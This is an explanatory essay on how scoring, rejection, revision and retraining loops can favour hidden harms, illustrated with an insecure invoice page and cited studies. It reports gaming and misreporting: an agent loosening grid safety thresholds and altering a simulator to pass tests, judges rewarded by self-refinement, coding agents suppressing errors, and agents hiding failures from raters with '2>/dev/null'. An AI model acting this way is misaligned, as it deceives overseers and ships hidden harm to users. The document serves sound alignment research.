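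Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The score counts only revenue and engagement, so the system raises those two and lowers the others. At first this also raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. But the system can still increase the score, so it continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

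Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this kind of optimisation converges, it drives every unscored attribute to its minimum. They assume that people value every attribute, that limited resources force a trade-off between attributes, that the score never changes, and that the optimiser eventually pushes the score as high as it can go. They also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large, which also requires that an unscored attribute can fall very far and that large amounts of the scored ones cannot make up for it.

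Best-of-n only partly meets these assumptions. It can choose only among pages the model would have written anyway, so it rarely gets close to the highest possible score. The trade-off may also be slight. An access check on the invoice page takes a line or two of code, and leaving it out gains almost nothing that a judge would reward. The earlier Django example had a real trade-off, because the safe version was slower.

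A much more capable system could search far beyond what today's models would write. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment well and picks whatever action leads to the highest-scoring outcome. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The danger in this model comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random could hardly get a code change accepted and so would do neither.

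The designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, much as the user of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump ruled out explosions. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a score must contain to be safe without such repairs. Their lower bound is roughly the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by 1/p, where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. Most outcomes that a designer might describe are out of reach, so the score needs to cover perhaps millions or billions of alternatives.

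The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the values of outcomes are independent, so that learning one reveals nothing about any other. Human judgements don't meet this assumption. Someone who objects to one customer reading another's invoice will object whichever customer it is. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the number of alternatives would remain enormous. But that conclusion depends on a whole group being about as hard to reach as any single outcome in it. If a broad group such as "nobody reads anyone else's invoice" is within reach half the time, the second factor is only 2.

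They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Even among scores that contain very little information about what people want, at least one does better than no optimisation if pursued gently enough, provided that some of the actions available from the start are better than others. Gao and colleagues' measurements, which rise before they fall, fit this pattern, and so does the recommendation system as it goes from 16 to 20.

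### Scoring cautiously and stopping early

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer attempts, but that loses some of the benefit. Several other methods are designed to keep more of it.

One approach is to distrust high scores for unusual outputs. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on responses unlike those it has seen, so they subtracted a penalty proportional to its error from the reward model's score. They tested this on three sets of reasoning problems, using a small language model with up to 512 attempts per problem. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of attempts, followed by the accuracy at 512.

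| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On school maths, the penalty removed most of the decline. More surprisingly, on the two harder sets, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model's score gave the best results (last column). On BIG-Bench Hard, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 512 was almost always wrong.

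A penalty for being unusual will not protect the engineer if the harm is common. If most of the model's invoice pages lack an access check, a page without one looks typical, and a page with an elaborate check might be penalized. A quantilizer has the same weakness, since it is only as safe as the distribution it starts from.

Another approach limits how far selection can favour improbable outputs in general. Sriraman and Block propose a version of best-of-n with such a limit and prove that its performance does not get worse as n grows if it is properly tuned. An earlier method of this kind, by Huang and colleagues, also had strong guarantees, but Sriraman and Block report that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly matched or beat it in practice.

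Their guarantee concerns the win rate, which is how often the chosen output beats another in a comparison. This suits chatbots, since developers usually evaluate them that way, but it is a poor fit for rare, serious harms. Suppose 99 pages in 100 are slightly better than the alternative and the last one leaks every invoice. The win rate is 99%, the same as if the last page had an ugly font. Sriraman and Block show that a reward model's accuracy in judging which of two typical outputs is better does not guarantee good average quality.

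Early stopping aims to estimate the turnover while attempts are still being sampled. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores seen so far, treat the higher one as the right answers and the lower one as the wrong answers, and estimate n* from them. If the lower curve is wider, they stop sampling once the number of attempts reaches the estimate, but never before 32. This beat ordinary best-of-n with far fewer attempts on data where accuracy would otherwise have fallen, but brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising.

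The method needs no answer key, but it depends on right answers scoring higher on average. If a group of attempts scored well because of a hidden flaw, the method would count them as right answers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the score. In their model, a person can keep gaining value by regularly revising which attributes the score counts. In the recommendation example, she would have to notice that diversity and well-being were falling and add them to the score in time. This does little for qualities that nobody measures.

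### Reward models and human judges

Most of these results concern reward models, while the worry about hidden harm often concerns people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved, describe the human choices that reward models learn from as noisy, subjective and different from one rater to the next. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers output A to output B with probability

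1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

where rA and rB are the scores of the two outputs. If A scores one point higher, a rater should prefer it 73% of the time.

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, only the difference between two pages' scores matters, so adding ten points to both would change nothing. The comparisons show which page people prefer, but not whether either is good enough to publish. A reward model therefore works well for best-of-n, but a loop that retries until an attempt is adequate also needs someone to work out which score counts as adequate.

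A preference also does not show why the rater chose one answer over another. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, a rater asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change and suggested checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, perhaps because it was correct, because it was longer or because it sounded careful. A reward model that learned to favor the careful tone would still predict the preferred answer in most pairs, but the answer it scored highest out of a thousand might be wrong and full of caveats.

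A reward model can be wrong because it mispredicts raters' judgments or because it accurately predicts mistaken ones. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues measure only the first kind of error, because they define true quality as whatever the gold model prefers. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and mention raters who choose outputs that only appear to do what they wanted. Mistakes of that kind let hidden harms through, so the gold scores in such experiments could keep rising while hidden harms became more common.

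The studies of maths problems come closer to measuring hidden harm because they check each chosen answer against the correct one. The fall from 79.3% to 71.5% on school maths is therefore a fall in real accuracy, regardless of how a rater would have judged the answers. But these problems have definite answers that a program can check, and nobody has a complete list of what might be wrong with an invoice page.

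A human judge also won't read 60,000 pages to choose one. An engineer who picks one page from four selects only mildly, with a KL divergence of at most 0.64. Even if she always preferred a harmful page to a harmless one, she would raise a 2% base rate of harmful pages to at most 7.8%. But if a reward model has already cut a thousand drafts down to the four she sees, the total selection is much stronger, without her noticing.

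## Revising the same work after a rejection

An engineer who sends a rejected invoice page back with a complaint gets a new version that keeps most of the old lines. If the page lacked an access check and she complained only about the totals, the new version will probably lack the check too. Four revisions may therefore give her little more than one chance of getting a page with the check, whereas four fresh attempts would give her four.

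The calculation for resampling assumed that every attempt is equally likely to carry a hidden harm, whatever came before it. For revisions we need two other numbers: r, the chance that a revision removes a hidden harm already in the page, and i, the chance that it introduces one into a page that had none. If h is the chance that the current version carries a hidden harm, the chance for the next version is

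h × (1 − r) + (1 − h) × i

Over many rounds, the chance of hidden harm moves towards i / (r + i) wherever it started, so repeated revision can make good code worse as well as improve bad code. If r is 15% and i is 5%, the long-run rate is 25%. After ten rounds, a 2% chance of hidden harm rises to about 23%, and a 60% chance falls to about 29%.

The ceiling on filtering no longer applies either, because revision can create harms that were not there before.

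### Removing the complaint without the cause

Suppose the invoice page crashes for one test customer, with an error message about a missing tax rate. One revision looks up the rate that applied when the company issued the invoice. Another ignores the error, which drops that invoice from the list. The page loads in both versions.

Suppressing the error is often easier than fixing its cause, because it doesn't require knowing why the rate was missing. It also turns a visible failure into a hidden harm. By contrast, a loop that only resamples discards a page that crashes, along with its fault.

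*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working system of AI agents in which an audit program counted checks that had failed but not checks that had crashed, so it reported that everything was in order while some checks were not running. A bug in the audit caused this, not a rejection, but anyone who read the report was in as bad a position as the engineer with the missing invoice.

Coding agents also leave the cause of a problem in place when they misread the request. One issue in *Confident and Wrong* concerned Astropy, an astronomy library that silently converted one kind of data when a user added it to a table. The fix was to delete the four lines that did the conversion. In all five of its runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way.

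In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent systems, all running the small model GPT-4o-mini, insecure code to rewrite or repair. Out of 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 in which the result passed the functional checks but was still insecure. The most common fault, in 42 cases, was that the agent had kept the dangerous command. In one of these, the program built a system command from a user's input, a flaw related to SQL injection. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the command. In another 52 cases, the repair introduced a vulnerability that the original code didn't have.

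Several of the systems included a reviewer agent, and in the confirmed cases it rarely objected to the flaw. But Bai and colleagues looked only at flaws that reached the final output, so we can't tell from their data how many others the reviewers stopped.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a general argument for expecting this kind of near miss. Suppose a system ranks action X highest, and its programmers add a penalty for X. The system will then probably choose an action that scores nearly as well but avoids the penalty, and that action is often very similar to X.

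In Arbital's main example, programmers build an AI to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalize that, it switches to cocaine. When they penalize every listed drug, it starts to research an unlisted one. Further patches lead it to plan a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay people to do it, then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more patch, it goes back to taking out the garbage. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to alter, it notices that it could rewire human brains to produce their own opiates.

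Like the patches to the Outcome Pump, each penalty excludes only what the programmers have thought of. But the cocaine plan was no harder to spot than the heroin plan, so the story alone doesn't show that rejection makes bad plans less visible. That conclusion also requires the programmers to keep rejecting every bad plan they recognise. Then the first bad plan to survive is one they fail to recognise or, as in the story, can no longer stop.

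The argument makes three assumptions. First, the system must be searching for something that meets a fixed criterion, and the penalty must not change that criterion. Second, there must be too many options for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can check every square and confirm that none is a close substitute for the centre, but nobody can check every way of making people happy. Third, the system must lack a complete account of what people value in that domain. A chess program needs no such patches, because it has an exact definition of winning. Arbital's story also depends on the AI becoming more capable, since new bad plans appear when it gains new options. But a model revising an invoice page has much the same abilities in the fifth round as in the first.

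Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, met all these conditions when it designed fleets for a naval wargame. A commenter under the LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes Lenat's account. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. The new rules opened other loopholes, such as having a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

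Eurisko's goal was to win under whatever rules applied. A coding model's goal is less clear. If the goal is to stop the complaints, the engineer's error message works like a penalty, and suppressing the error is a good solution. If the goal is to give her a page that works, the message is evidence about what is wrong. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, then a blue one after its owner forbids breaking white ones, and so on through the colours. It suggests that the robot could treat these prohibitions as examples and work out that it shouldn't break vases.

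A commenter thought neural networks might do this naturally, because "don't break vases" is a simpler rule than a list of colours. Another replied that favouring simple rules helps only when the rule we want is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience may be "get the button pressed".

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's entry, read the argument as a case against one kind of design, a system that maximises an explicit goal with a list of exceptions. He thought this design so clearly hopeless that nobody sensible would pursue it. Yudkowsky expected advanced systems to maximise something over a rich range of options, and he suspected that this was their real disagreement. The Astropy runs don't settle it, because a simple misreading explains them without assuming that the system had a fixed aim.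 Near misses can therefore occur in systems that don't meet Arbital's conditions, but in those systems there is less reason to expect a new one after every patch.

### What review leaves out

Objecting to something on the page is easier than noticing what is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this using answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers that developers use to grade AI systems. A key can include wrong answers, which lowers its precision (the share of listed answers that are right), or omit right ones, which lowers its recall (the share of right answers that are listed).

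Suppose a question has ten right answers, and a draft key lists six of them plus two wrong ones. Its precision is 75% and its recall 60%. A reviewer strikes out one wrong answer and then, in a second round, the other. Precision rises to 86% and then to 100%, but recall stays at 60%. In general, if K is the key before a round of review and D is the set of wrong answers the reviewer removes, then

- precision after review = (right answers in K) / (size of K − size of D), which is at least as high as before;
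- recall after review = (right answers in K) / (all right answers), which is the same as before.

However many rounds follow, the four missing answers stay missing.

This holds by definition for a reviewer who can only remove things. One who can also add things might do better. Chen and colleagues imagine such a reviewer, who can ask about any answer she thinks of and always learns whether it is right. If she doesn't know how many right answers exist and can't try every candidate, she can never be sure that the answer key is complete, because a right answer she hasn't thought of would leave all her results unchanged. She may still think of a missing answer, and if she knew the total, she would at least know that something was missing. This limit applies to people as much as to AI.

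The researchers measured how often reviewers find omissions using 240 keys, each listing the words that match a dictionary definition. They added two wrong words to each key or deleted two right ones, then asked a model to correct it.

| Reviewer | Added wrong words caught | Deleted right words restored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% |
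| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 57% |

The stronger models restored more words partly because they added more words of every kind. When nothing was wrong with the key, the 72B model still added more than five words on average, while the 14B model added about one. Some of the added words may have been real synonyms that the dictionary lacked.

A second test avoided that problem by giving GPT-5.1 a list of 15 words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter". GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong words and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it also added words to 54% of the keys that were already complete. Chen and colleagues subtract these false alarms and conclude that its success with omissions was barely distinguishable from its tendency to add words. That seems too harsh, since adding any unneeded word is easier than naming the missing one. Going by the raw figures, a strong reviewer seems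 to find many omissions, though fewer than wrong inclusions.

GPT-5.1 also removed words from 64% of the complete keys, although every word in those keys belonged there. Real review can therefore lower recall, which the formal argument assumes stays constant.

Weak evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. In a system that produced school test questions and had an AI challenge each draft answer key, the errors in the final keys included 316 omitted answers and 33 wrongly included ones. An AI grader identified these errors, but it repeated only a quarter of its "fail" verdicts on such questions when it graded them again.

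In most of these experiments, models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason while writing a key for a mechanical rule, its keys became almost perfect, so reasoning may help reviewers too. Reasoning helps less when no simple rule defines what belongs, as with an invoice page.

### What a rejection achieves

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened after each rejection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. Each reviewer then accepted or rejected the same 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers. The reviewers included Gemini itself and gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini saw the criticism and revised the solution once.

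| Result of the rejection | Gemini reviewing itself | gpt-oss-20b reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 9 (15%) | 12 (43%) |
| Answer did not change | 24 (41%) | 4 (14%) |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong answer | 23 (39%) | 12 (43%) |
| Right answer became wrong | 3 (5%) | 0 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 |

Gemini caught more of its own errors than the outside reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, did, but it also rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers. It kept 15 of those answers despite its own criticism and changed the other three, making them wrong. The final scores were 58 with self-review and 64 with the outside reviewer. A third reviewer, the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, rejected only two solutions and changed no answers.

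Part of the gap between 15% and 43% arises because some of the rejected answers were already right and so couldn't be repaired. Among the wrong answers each reviewer rejected, Gemini repaired 9 of 41 (22%) after its own criticism and 12 of 27 (44%) after the other model's. The outside reviewer may also have caught errors that were easier to fix. Because that reviewer differed from Gemini in both ability and origin, the study doesn't show which difference mattered, despite its title.

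The third row matters most for hidden harm. After more than a third of each reviewer's rejections, Gemini replaced the rejected answer with a different wrong one. The reviewers didn't see the revised answers, so we don't know how many of these new errors they would have accepted. The study also covers only one model, one round of revision and problems with numerical answers.

Earlier work also found problems with letting one model both write and judge. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays for five rounds, guided by comments and scores from a second copy of GPT-3.5. The judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, whose scores dropped in the last round. The researchers called this in-context reward hacking because the score rose without the quality it was supposed to measure, and without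 any training. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the preceding conversation gave scores close to the human ones. With GPT-4 the effect was weaker, and human ratings rose in the later rounds. Both models are now long out of date, but the finding about the judge still suggests the simple precaution of having someone who hasn't followed the revisions look at the result.

### Ten rounds of improvement

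People who argue that repeated revision makes code less secure often cite *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025). The researchers started with ten short C and Java programs that they had checked for vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to revise each program for ten rounds, feeding each result into the next round. They did this with four kinds of request: to make the code faster, add features, make it more secure, or simply improve it. This produced 400 programs.

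Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the early rounds and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to 67, and requests for security to 38. In one chain, GPT-4o removed a memory-safety check in the first round to make the code faster. Even when the request was for security, only 27% of the rounds made the code more secure.

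The best-known result, a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, is hard to interpret. It appears in the abstract, but the results section doesn't give the underlying counts. The starting programs had no known vulnerabilities, and a percentage rise can't be calculated from zero, so the comparison must be with some later round.

The study also provides limited evidence about rejection because nobody reviewed or rejected anything between rounds. The programs started with no known flaws, so their security could only stay the same or get worse. A chain that began with insecure programs might have improved. The study does show that i is well above zero for an older model that keeps changing code without a particular fault to fix.

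*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 24 programs in Python and Java. With GPT-4o, an automatic scanner found more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start in 43.7% of the chains. The share was lower with newer models: 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. But the figures for the newer models count only serious vulnerabilities, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

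The same study then added rejection, which makes it one of the few direct tests of whether rejecting visible failures selects for hidden ones. In runs with GPT-5-Nano, the researchers tried three rejection rules, discarding revisions that triggered new scanner warnings, revisions that failed the program's tests, or revisions that did either. Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether the final code had more hidden security problems than the original, such as missing checks that the scanner would overlook.

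| Revisions discarded | Chains with more serious scanner findings | Chains with more hidden problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Those with new scanner warnings | 0% | 20.8% |
| Those that failed tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Those that did either | 0% | 12.5% |

In the second row, the visible problems vanished and the hidden ones became more common, as we would expect if rejecting visible failures selects for hidden harms. But if each method ran on 96 chains, as the scanner figures suggest, the rise from 12.5% to 20.8% is only from 12 chains to 20, which could be chance. The last row also counts against a real effect, because using both filters together brought the rate back to 12.5%.

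The researchers suggest that the model took a clean scan as a sign of safety and then made bolder changes. Their measurements don't support this, since the total amount of code changed was almost the same with and without the scanner filter. A simpler possibility is that the scanner blocked some harmful revisions and didn't otherwise affect the process, in which case the hidden problems should have stayed about as common as before.

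Some of the hidden problems came directly from the request. When asked to simplify a program, the model deleted the function that validated users' input. The scanner didn't flag the deletion because the database commands were still written safely. When the researchers also listed the security-critical parts of each program and rejected any revision that removed one, the share of chains with more hidden problems fell to 2.1%.

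### When feedback repairs the cause

A complaint is more likely to lead to a real repair if it identifies the cause. Tanveer cites earlier research in which language models were poor at finding mistakes in their own reasoning but reliably corrected them once shown where they were. In the *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* experiments, about 23% of retries after a rejection succeeded when the system kept no lessons from its failures, compared with 53% when it recorded why revisions had failed and passed the lessons on.

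The amount of code being repaired also matters. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) had models look for vulnerabilities in AI-written web applications and repair them, then ran functional tests and simulated attacks on the results. Several rounds produced more code that was both working and secure than a single round did, but not consistently. The gains were clearest when the model repaired one file at a time and least reliable when it worked on a whole project. Even detailed reports of a vulnerability did not always lead to a successful repair.

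Feedback can also supply the right answer. In one experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a model wrote sets of tests for 164 programming exercises, and only 21% of the sets accepted a program known to be correct. Usually the model had chosen a sensible input but worked out the wrong result for it. The researchers replaced the wrong results with those the correct program returned for the same inputs. After that, 69% of the sets accepted the correct program, and those sets still rejected about 95% of faulty programs. This method requires an existing correct program, which an engineer asking for a new page does not have.

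If the engineer reports only that the invoice page crashed, the model can resolve the complaint by ignoring the error. A better report would say that the tax rate is missing on invoices from before 2019 and that this customer's list should contain twelve invoices. The first detail points to the cause, and the second lets the engineer detect a version that ignores the error, because its list will be too short. Neither detail gives the model a reason to add the access check.

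## Training a model on what reviewers accept

If a company trains its model on verdicts like the engineer's, each invoice page she accepts makes the model more likely to write similar pages, even if the page she accepted has no access check.

The company might fine-tune the model on accepted outputs, training it further to produce outputs like them. This method leaves out the rejected outputs. RLHF uses them too, usually through a reward model.

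### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose fine-tuning works perfectly, so that the new model's outputs match the accepted ones in every respect. Its rate of hidden harm is then the rate among accepted outputs, which Bayes' rule gives for a single round. Over several rounds it is easier to work with odds, the ratio of harmful outputs to harmless ones, because the acceptance rate cancels out:

odds after t rounds = starting odds × (P(accepted given harm) / P(accepted given no harm))^t

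If 1% of invoice pages carry a hidden harm, the odds that a page is harmful are 1:99. If harmful pages pass twice as often as harmless ones, the odds become 2:99 after one round and 4:99 after two. After five rounds they are 32:99, so 24% of pages are harmful. The table gives the share of harmful pages for this and other ratios.

| How often harmful pages pass | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
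|---|---|---|---|
| Half as often as harmless ones | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Equally often | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.1 times as often | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1.5 times as often | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| Twice as often | 2% | 24% | 91% |

If pages with hidden harms are as likely to pass review as pages without them, training on accepted pages doesn't change the share of harmful pages, however strict the reviewer is. If hidden harms tend to come with visible carelessness, that share falls, and the reduction compounds over rounds. But if harmful pages are 10% more likely to pass than harmless ones, a difference nobody would notice in a single round of review, their share rises from 1% to 54% after 50 rounds.

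The ratio may not last that long. Suppose harmful pages pass 80% of the time and harmless ones 40%, and the reviewer always gives the same page the same verdict. After one round, a model that copies the accepted pages writes only pages that pass. The odds that a page is harmful have doubled to 2:99 and stay there, because the reviewer has nothing left to reject. For the odds to keep doubling, harmless pages must go on failing more often than harmful ones. This can happen if the reviewer is inconsistent, if she picks the best of several pages instead of applying a fixed standard, or if the model keeps making new visible mistakes.

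### Retraining on the outputs people pick

Image generators such as Midjourney offer several versions of a picture, and users choose the one they like. Developers then train new models on datasets that include some of the chosen pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens as this cycle repeats.

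In their analysis, a person picks one of K outputs with probability proportional to e^r, where r measures how much people like the output. No output can become more than K times as likely in one round, the same limit as for best-of-n. When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

RLHF with a penalty on KL divergence leads to something very similar. If p₀ is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result gives each output x a probability proportional to

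p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

So t rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/t. If the odds double in each round, the difference in r is log 2, or 0.69. RLHF with β = 1/5 then multiplies the odds by e^(0.69 × 5), or 32, the same as five rounds of doubling. People who share their favourite pictures online can therefore have much the same effect on later models as a company that deliberately trains on human preferences.

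Ferbach and colleagues proved that if each model in a series trains only on picked outputs, the series converges to the best-liked outputs that the first model could produce. They also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each round they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 and retrained the generator on those. A classifier picked the images, favouring those it could classify confidently, whatever the class. The ten classes started out about equally common but became increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A hidden harm can spread in the same way if it happens to be associated with something reviewers like.

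When two thirds of the training images were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the classifier's confidence still rose before levelling off. In the invoice example, suppose harmful pages pass twice as often as harmless ones, but half of each round's training data consists of unfiltered pages from the original model. The harmful share then reaches 3.3% after five rounds instead of 24%, and eventually settles at about 7%. If that half instead came from careful programmers and contained no hidden harms, the share would slowly fall. Mixing pulls the model towards the reference data, so how much it helps depends on how safe those data are.

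The KL penalty in RLHF can also limit how much training amplifies a hidden harm, provided that the penalty is measured from a fixed starting point. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that generates candidate discoveries, checks them and trains on those it accepts. If the penalty only discourages large changes from the previous round, an output's advantages add up without limit. If it also discourages moving away from a fixed base distribution, no output can become more than e^C times as likely as it was under that distribution. Apart from any distortion present at the start, C is the strength of the training signal times the range of scores, divided by the strength of the anchoring. If C is 1, a harm with a base rate of 1% can reach at most 2.7%. If C is 10, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which is too large to constrain that harm. A company that trains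 each new model from the last one, and measures the penalty from there, has no fixed anchor.

The same analysis covers checkers that make mistakes. Suppose half of a system's attempts are invalid and the checker accepts 2% of those, so 1% of all attempts are false acceptances. When 20% of attempts are valid and new, about 5% of the new material is wrong. Once the easy discoveries run out and only 1% of attempts are valid and new, half of the new material is wrong. Avestimehr and colleagues add that training on an accepted error can make similar errors more likely. Anchoring limits this effect but leaves the error in the data. A checker that never accepts an invalid result, such as the proof checkers mathematicians use, avoids the problem.

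The reviewers can change as well as the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that people gradually come to like what they see more of, and cite experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted their users' opinions. Under this assumption, if the model trains only on outputs people picked, an output that starts with a large enough lead can take over completely, even if people with different initial tastes would have settled on another. With enough reference data in the mix, training reaches the same outcome from any starting point. The engineer's expectations could drift too. If she sees enough invoice pages without an access check, a page without one may start to look normal.

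### Weeds that came to look like rice

Farmers in Asia ran a loop of this kind for centuries when they weeded their rice paddies by hand, pulling up whatever stood out. Common barnyard grass is easy to spot because it sprawls and has red stems. But many of the weeds in paddies stand upright, have green stems, and are hard to tell from young rice.

The Soviet botanist Vavilov suggested in the 1930s that weeds adapt by evolving to resemble crops, but the idea remained disputed. A 2019 study compared the genomes of 328 barnyard grass plants from the Yangtze basin. According to Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019), the plants that resembled rice had a smaller angle between their shoots, less genetic diversity than the others, and signs of selection in some regions of the genome. The two groups separated about 1,000 years ago, when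 the region's population was growing quickly and needed more rice.

Barnyard grass is also a major weed in the United States, but the form that mimics rice has never become widespread in the main rice region there. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates in WashU's *Hiding in plain sight* that this is because American farmers use machines, so no one is in the field picking out plants that look wrong. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* reports that barnyard grass has evolved resistance to herbicides where farmers rely on them. In each case the weeds became better at surviving the method farmers used against them.

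These findings concern the appearance of the surviving weeds. They don't show that weeding increased the number of weeds in the paddies, and it presumably left far fewer. The study is therefore good evidence that removing visible problems can make the remaining ones harder to see, but weak evidence that it increases total harm.

The comparison with AI also has limits. A weed that the farmer misses leaves seeds, but an invoice page with a flaw that the engineer misses affects later output only if someone trains a model on it. Plants vary through random mutation over hundreds of generations, whereas training can change a model's behaviour across many tasks in days, so it can both introduce hidden harms and correct them faster. Unlike a rice farmer, a developer who discovers what the reviewers missed can add examples of it to the training data or go back to an older model.

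### What raters see and what happened

People who rate an AI agent's work often see only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what RLHF does in such cases. In its main example, an agent installs graphics software on a user's computer, and a rater judges it from the log. The agent can add "2>/dev/null" to a command to discard error messages. If the installation then fails, the log has no record of it, and the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

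Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 4 points to the user, a failure with an error message costs 2, and a hidden failure costs 3, because nobody knows that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. The agent's options have these true values:

- installing with normal messages: 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1
- installing with error messages hidden: 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5
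- skipping the installation: 0

The rater sees the successes and the error messages, so she values the first option correctly. When the log shows neither a success nor an error, she thinks the agent either hid a failure, with probability p, or skipped the installation. She therefore values such a log at −3p, and values hiding errors at 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3p = 2 − 1.5p. This is more than 1 whenever p is below two thirds. If she puts p at 20%, she rates hiding errors at 1.7 on average, and RLHF trains the agent to do it. In simulations, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched between hiding errors and installing normally exactly where a calculation of this kind predicted.

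Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent looks better because the rater overestimates it more. A very suspicious rater may instead underestimate the agent. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can turn on a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. If the rater takes silence to mean that the agent did nothing, RLHF favours the long log. They call this overjustification: the agent gives up some real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

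Their main theorem is that at least one of these two problems occurs whenever certain conditions hold. What happened must fully determine what the rater sees. She must choose between outputs according to the value she expects each to have, with the kind of randomness that reward models usually assume. RLHF must treat her as if she saw everything, have unlimited comparisons and find the behaviour that looks best to her. That behaviour must not be truly best, and the truly best behaviour it is compared with must not look best to her.

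The proof uses the fact that, for any behaviour, the average apparent value minus the average true value equals the rater's average overestimate minus her average underestimate. The behaviour that RLHF picks looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so this difference is larger for it. On average, the rater must therefore overestimate it more than she does the best behaviour (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification).

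The invoice page may not meet the last condition. If pages with and without an access check look identical to raters, the safe page ties for looking best. The theorem then does not apply, and the ratings do not push the model towards either kind of page. The theorem does apply if the check has a drawback that raters notice, such as an extra login screen.

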